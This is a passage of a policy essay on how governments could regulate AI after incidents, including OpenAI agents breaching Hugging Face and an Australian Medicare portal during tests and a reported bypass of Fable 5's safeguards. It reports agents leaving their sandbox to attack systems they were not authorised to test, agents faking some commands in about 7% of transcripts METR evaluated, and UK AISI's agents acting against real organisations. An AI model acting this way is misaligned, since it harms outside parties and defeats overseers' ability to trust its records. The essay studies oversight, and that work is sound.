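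The main proposal is to require AI companies to report incidents within a set time. The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic told Parliament they would welcome such a law and acknowledged that they currently decide for themselves whether to notify anyone. Albanese also plans a regulator that can evaluate models and impose penalties. The legislation is due in 2027.

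A reporting deadline covers the four weeks in which OpenAI knew about the breach and did not tell Australia, but not the eight weeks before that, when the company had apparently not noticed it. To notice breaches sooner, companies would have to monitor their agents while they run. Kwon told the hearing that OpenAI now does this, with an alarm that goes off when a model uses the internet in a way it shouldn't. He said this had let the company warn the New South Wales government about another breach within 48 hours.

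The review also asked officials to consider a criminal offence for developers that fail to take reasonable steps to prevent a model from doing harm. The AI researcher Toby Walsh supports criminal liability for the people in charge, because he thinks the companies are too rich for fines to matter. But a company facing prosecution may be slower to admit a breach that nobody else has noticed, so the review suggests exploring protections for those who report promptly. These protections would have to cover the report without excusing earlier negligence, or a developer could avoid responsibility just by reporting the breach.

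OpenAI is unlikely to be punished for the June breach. The Australian Federal Police opened no investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime, and ABC News reports that it is unclear whether the agent broke any Australian law.

### What the word "test" leaves open

Permission for a security test covers only particular systems, so calling a run a "security test" doesn't show whether it was harmful or safe. OpenAI could authorise attacks on its own machines but not on Hugging Face's, so the run was an intrusion on Hugging Face's machines even though it was a test on OpenAI's. An official who can't read an exploit can still ask which systems the agents reached and whether each system's owner had agreed.

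Regulators should not rely on the agents' own records to establish what the agents did. In about 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated, agents had successfully faked some of their commands, though METR said this was on a small scale. The victim's logs are a useful check on those records. Services Australia searched its logs to see whether the agent had done more than OpenAI's email described.

Expert testers can also lose control of a test, as UK AISI did when its agents took unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations on the live internet. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* reports that OpenAI called incidents involving UK AISI and the testing company Irregular separate from the Hugging Face attack. A government that requires developers to contain their tests and report escapes should therefore apply the same rules to its own testers.

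Banning such tests would also be a mistake, because regulators need the results. Testers can keep monitoring a model even if they have to switch off its safeguards. OpenAI says the system-level guardrails on its public products would have identified the attack on Hugging Face as unsafe. If so, OpenAI could have let the models attempt dangerous tasks in the sandbox while a separate system monitored them for any attempt to leave it.

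## What the cases share, where they differ, and what capacity a regulator needs

Most of the officials in these cases could have asked someone who understood the technical facts. The day before Missouri's governor announced a criminal investigation, the state already had an FBI agent's opinion that nobody had broken into its network. The Commerce Secretary had a testing office in his own department. A shortage of experts therefore doesn't fully explain the officials' mistakes, and a regulator that only hires more experts could repeat them.

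### Six cases side by side

| Case | Who supplied the evidence | Baseline comparison before acting | Specialists consulted and heeded | Could the affected party answer? | Instrument | Time to correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5, 2026 | Amazon; five other companies also called | None known from the government; Anthropic offered its own | The NSA reportedly yes; CAISI had little influence | Yes, in calls that afternoon | Private export letter, effective at once | 14 days for some Mythos 5 users, 18 for Fable 5 |
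| GPT-5.6, 2026 | Not public | Not public | CAISI seems to have had a small part | Yes, OpenAI negotiated and agreed | Request to limit the release | No order to correct |
| Intrusion software draft, 2015 | Governments worried about spyware sales | None; BIS asked the public what the rule would affect | BIS did not act on warnings in 2014, but did act on comments in 2015 | Yes, for two months | Published draft, never in force | About 2½ years to a better international text, almost 7 to the American rule |
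| Missouri, 2021 | A journalist | None known | An FBI agent saw no intrusion; the governor went ahead | Investigators interviewed him only after the governor had accused him | Criminal investigation | 4 months |
| Iowa, 2019 | An alarm, and the testers' own papers | Not relevant | Six officers accepted the papers; the sheriff overruled them | Yes, on the spot | Arrest and felony charges | Months until the county dropped the charges, over 6 years to a settlement |
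| Medicare portal, 2026 | OpenAI, 83 days after the breach | Not relevant | The agency used its penetration testers, but told the AI Safety Institute nine days late | OpenAI was the source | The agency took its own site offline | 5 days from OpenAI's email |

The entry on the NSA depends on one unnamed White House official. According to Hindustan Times' *90-min ultimatum, tense calls, wellness retreat*, which summarises Politico's reporting, officials reviewed Amazon's findings with the agency before the order, and the agency believed there was enough evidence of a serious vulnerability. If that is right, officials did consult specialists, and ignorance is a weaker explanation for the order. But reviewing Amazon's findings is different from testing the technique on harder code or rival models, and the NSA had less than a day to run such tests.

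Missouri, Iowa and the 2015 draft were false alarms, and on the public evidence Fable 5 looks like one too. In all four cases, people with relevant knowledge had already given a less alarming assessment: an FBI agent, six officers, several digital rights groups and Anthropic's own staff. The decision-maker could ignore them without explaining why.

Errors were less consistently linked to haste. The sheriff in Iowa decided within hours and the Commerce Department within a day, but BIS had 17 months to write its draft and still included bug reports. The chance to reply didn't reliably help either. The testers in Iowa showed their papers, and Anthropic's chief executive made his case in three calls, but the officials did not accept their answers. A hearing is more useful when the decision-maker can check the other side's claims or has someone who can.

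The choice of instrument affected how much harm a mistake did more than how likely a mistake was. Researchers spent some time writing comments on BIS's faulty draft, while the decisions in Missouri and Iowa left people under threat of prosecution for months.

Six cases can't prove that any of these features causes error. The cases are well known because people argued about them, whereas an official who investigates a warning and sensibly drops it rarely makes the news. Several features also occur together, so it is hard to tell whether the June letter went wrong because it was private, because it was quick or because nobody had tested the claim. To separate the effects of these features, a researcher would need a regulator's full record of warnings, including the ones it dismissed.

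### When to shut down, wait or limit

Doctors face a similar choice when a patient may have a dangerous disease and a test takes time. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* gives the example of malaria, which doctors may treat even when it is not very probable, because it can kill quickly. They want to be almost certain of the diagnosis before starting chemotherapy, because it is toxic. *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* describes two thresholds. The doctor does nothing if the probability of disease is below the lower threshold, tests first if it is between the two, and treats without testing if it is above the upper one.

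The same method works for a reported bypass. All the numbers below are invented, and the costs are in arbitrary units:

- A needless, open-ended shutdown costs 100, including the harm to defenders who lose the model.
- If the bypass is serious and nobody acts, the harm is 1,000, of which 200 comes in the first three days.
- An expert test takes three days, costs 2 and gives the right answer 90% of the time, whether or not the bypass is serious.
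- A three-day limit, such as sending every request about code to a weaker model, costs 10 if it turns out to be needless.
- A shutdown or a limit stops all the harm while it lasts.

Let *p* be the probability that the bypass is serious. The table gives the expected cost of each choice.

| Choice | Formula | *p* = 1% | *p* = 3% | *p* = 20% | *p* = 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shut down at once | 100(1 − *p*) | 99 | 97 | 80 | 40 |
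| Leave the model alone | 1,000*p* | 10 | 30 | 200 | 600 |
| Wait for the test | 12 + 270*p* | 15 | 20 | 66 | 174 |
| Limit for three days and test | 22 + 60*p* | 23 | 24 | 34 | 58 |

The expected loss from waiting for the test is 280*p* + 10(1 − *p*) + 2, or 12 + 270*p*, where *p* is the probability that the bypass is serious. A serious bypass causes 200 of harm during the wait, and the 10% chance that the test misses the danger and the other 800 follows adds an expected 80. If the bypass is harmless, the 10% chance of a needless shutdown adds an expected 10. The test itself adds 2 in either case. A temporary limit during the wait removes the 200 but adds 10 if the bypass is harmless.

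An official without testers can only shut the model down or leave it alone, and should shut it down once *p* passes about 9%. With testers, waiting for the test results is best when *p* is between about 2% and 24%, and an immediate shutdown is best above that. If the official can also impose a temporary limit, that is best from about 5% to 49%.

Caution without expertise can therefore be reasonable. An official with no testers who puts *p* at 20% should shut the model down, because that has an expected loss of 80 instead of 200. An official who can limit the model while testers work has an expected loss of 34. In this example, lacking testers more than doubles the expected loss from a sensible decision.

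When *p* is high, even a reassuring test result would not change the decision to shut down. If *p* is 60% and the test finds nothing serious, *p* falls to about 14%, which is still above the 11% threshold for a shutdown with 800 of harm still to come. *Rational use of Xpert testing in patients with presumptive TB* makes the same point about medical tests, which are useful only if they can move the probability across the threshold for treatment. In June, a harmless result for "fix this code" might not have changed the decision either, if officials had good evidence of the suspected Chinese access reported in Semafor's *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*.

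Whether waiting is the best choice depends heavily on how much harm occurs during the wait. If that harm is 20 instead of 200, waiting is better than an immediate shutdown as long as *p* is below about 42%. If it is 900, waiting is never the best choice. A model that anyone can download may be close to the 900 case, whereas Anthropic could withdraw Fable 5 at any time.

*Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) argues that when a risk spreads quickly, the consequences of delay can be orders of magnitude worse than those of early action, and that regulators may have to act on interim results from people who test models by attacking them. UK AISI's unfinished jailbreak of Fable 5 was one such result. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) adds that industries have used demands for better evidence to delay regulation, as in the debates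 over tobacco and fossil fuels. It argues that governments' first objective should be to find and study risks. The calculation supports both arguments up to a point, since a suspicion of 5% is enough to justify a short limit. It gives less support to an open-ended shutdown that officials impose before anyone has run a test.

The Commerce Department could probably have used a narrower measure on 12 June. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, calls export controls a blunt tool, but also reports that on 26 June Lutnick dropped the licence requirement for a list of named organisations and their foreign employees. Lutnick could have written such a list two weeks earlier, at least for the organisations already using Mythos 5. He could also have promised to review the order three days later, on the Monday when CAISI's head held technical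 meetings with Anthropic.

Temporary limits can stay in place too long, because an official who lifts one too early gets the blame for any attack, while the burden of keeping it is spread over many users. A limit that expires unless the official renews it with reasons would make this less likely.

### Testing each capacity against a case

Waiting for an expert test only works if someone is available to run it. Services Australia's penetration testers helped confirm the flaw in the Medicare portal by the second working day after staff read OpenAI's email. Missouri didn't need specialists, because a spokeswoman checked the journalist's finding in half an hour. Assessing Amazon's report did require security specialists, since only they could judge whether the exploit demonstration could do more than crash a program. The Federation of American Scientists suggests that 25% to 35% of an enlarged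 CAISI's staff should work on security, including attacks on models. Skilled staff can still misjudge warnings, as OpenAI's did with the alerts before the Hugging Face attack, so more than one team should see a serious one.

Testers also need the model with its safeguards, to check whether a bypass works, and without them, to measure how much harm a complete failure would allow. UK AISI tested Anthropic's models both ways, but only with the company's consent. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) suggests that governments could make consent more attractive by testing models for free and giving safety accreditations, which companies could use to attract customers or reduce insurance costs. That might persuade a small developer, but a company as well known as Anthropic has less need of accreditation, so a regulator would probably need a legal right to test its models.

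Standing baseline tests would have been the most useful capacity on 12 June. A regulator could keep a private collection of flawed code, sorted by which models can find the flaws, and test each important new model on it. Testers could then have compared the results of "fix this code" with stored results the same day. An administration official told Axios that anything at the level of Mythos or above would have to go through the administration. The government can't apply that rule consistently unless it regularly tests which models have reached that level.

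The tests have to stay current. European rules require companies to evaluate their models by the "state of the art". *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) expects this requirement to be hard to enforce if regulators lack timely information about what the models can do. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* proposes automating the tests to keep the cost down if the automated versions are good enough, though people would still have to check for cheating.

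The argument for secure computing is weaker, at least for disputes about jailbreaks, because testers can check jailbreaks on the developer's own servers. The Federation proposes a small centre with no connection to outside networks for the most sensitive tests, and would use national laboratories' computers for the rest. Such a centre takes a long time to build, so the Federation has good reason to want planning to start immediately, before a case requires one.

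An agreed severity scale would help officials make decisions in advance. They could agree, for example, that a developer must report anything above the lowest level within a day, and that a high level justifies a three-day limit while testers check it. The scale would not have settled the June dispute, because somebody still has to run the tests behind the score.

The cases most strongly support requiring officials to get an expert assessment and to explain in writing any decision that departs from it. An official would have to get the written assessment from a specialist body named in law before restricting a model, or within three days of doing so in an emergency. Naming the body in advance would stop officials from choosing whichever agency agrees with them, which is a real risk if the NSA and CAISI reached different views of Fable 5.

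The official should still make the final decision, because technical assessors may not know who is using a model. In June, Lutnick could have overruled a reassuring test by citing evidence of Chinese access, with the secret part in a classified annex. Federal prosecutors already work under a similar rule for hacking cases. In Missouri, such a duty would have required the governor's office to explain why it rejected the FBI agent's view before it called for a prosecution, but it could not have stopped the governor from publicly calling the journalist a hacker.

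The duty would still matter for Fable 5, because Lutnick kept the power to restrict it again. His letter of 30 June, quoted in iTnews' *US removes curbs on Anthropic's latest Fable and Mythos AI models*, allows the department to consider reimposing the licence requirement "should circumstances change" or if Anthropic breaks its commitments. The quoted passage doesn't set a technical standard for deciding whether circumstances have changed. Senator Mark Warner told CyberScoop that restrictions on advanced models may sometimes be warranted but need clear rules and consistent standards. He wants Congress to write into law a system for testing and approving models.

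None of these capacities would have helped much in the Iowa dispute over authority, or in the 83 days before OpenAI told Australia about the Medicare breach.

### Relying on the companies for evidence, staff and computing

A regulator that builds all this will still depend on the companies it regulates. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* predicts that much of the most advanced testing will always happen inside the leading developers. In *Improving Regulation of AI and Cybersecurity*, Ilona Cohen, the chief legal and policy officer of the security company HackerOne, told The Regulatory Review that companies often know about attacks and certain vulnerabilities earlier and in more detail than the government. She has an interest in close cooperation with industry, since HackerOne sells security services and hosts the programme through which researchers report Fable 5 jailbreaks to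 Anthropic. But the June and July cases support her claim. Amazon found the bypass, Anthropic published the comparison with other models, and OpenAI held most of the records of its agents' behaviour.

Such dependence can lead to regulatory capture, in which special interests shape what the state does. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that capture is more likely where technology changes quickly, companies know more than officials, and a few companies hold most of the resources. Capture can happen without corruption. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that regulators find it hard not to defer to companies that know more than they do.

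In the Fable 5 case, officials gave less weight to Anthropic, the company they were regulating, than to Amazon and five companies whose names and interests are still not public. This differs from the usual form of regulatory capture, in which officials defer to the company they regulate. But officials who can't check a company's claims can also err by distrusting it when it is right. According to Nolan, the presidential adviser David Sacks had earlier accused Anthropic of stoking fears about AI to capture its regulators. An official who believed him would have had a reason to discount what Anthropic said about the bypass.

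Companies also control what regulators learn. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) describes a circular problem with systems that developers use only internally. Regulators need information about a system to show that the law covers it, but they can't demand that information until they have shown that it does. The paper adds that accident reports don't show regulators what normal operations look like, so they can't tell what was unusual before an accident. Similarly, before the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI saw its agents misusing an internal server, but no outside body knew enough to ask about it.

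### Auditors, secondments and powers to investigate

Independent auditors could give officials a second opinion. The draft Great American AI Act would have CAISI license such auditors and require leading developers to hire one, but Transformer notes that developers would not have to follow the auditors' recommendations. *Both eyes open* (2023), a theoretical paper, argues that a market with many private regulators would be harder to capture than a single public body, because a company would have to collude with most of them. The paper doesn't claim to solve the problem of capture, and it overlooks that a company free to choose its auditor only has to find a lenient one. A public body could prevent this by assigning the auditor and collecting the fee itself.

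A company can influence an auditor in ways other than payment. METR took no money for its investigation of the Hugging Face attack, but OpenAI chose which week the investigators could examine. An auditor therefore also needs the right to choose the dates, systems and records it examines, and to publish its conclusions without the company's approval.

Secondments, in which a company's specialists work for the government for a year or two, would bring in people who know the latest models. *Both eyes open* describes a risk with this: people qualified to work for a regulator are often qualified to work in the industry too, so a company could reward a helpful official with a job. Excluding seconded staff from decisions about their former employers, and making them wait before they return, would reduce this risk. These rules should be public and apply to every company. When the White House removed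 Collin Burns from CAISI after four days, nobody outside could tell whether officials were worried about his independence or hostile to Anthropic.

Governments can also recruit from their own intelligence agencies. Transformer reports that UK AISI's interim director was previously chief AI officer at GCHQ, Britain's communications intelligence agency. People with that background don't depend on AI companies for their careers. But an intelligence agency may want to use a powerful hacking model itself, and so have an interest in who else can have one.

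A regulator could accept an offer of computing like Anthropic's for routine work and use its own machines, or a national laboratory's, when a result is in dispute. Evidence from companies with opposing interests would also help. On 12 June, for example, officials could have asked OpenAI to run Amazon's code through GPT-5.5. OpenAI had little reason to help Anthropic, so its confirmation that GPT-5.5 produced the same output would have been more convincing than Anthropic's word. However, OpenAI might have worried about attracting a similar order.

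Regulators will still need legal powers to obtain records that a company would prefer to withhold. The Federation suggests that the White House study whether the government needs an incident-reporting system with the power to demand documents, like that of the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates plane crashes.
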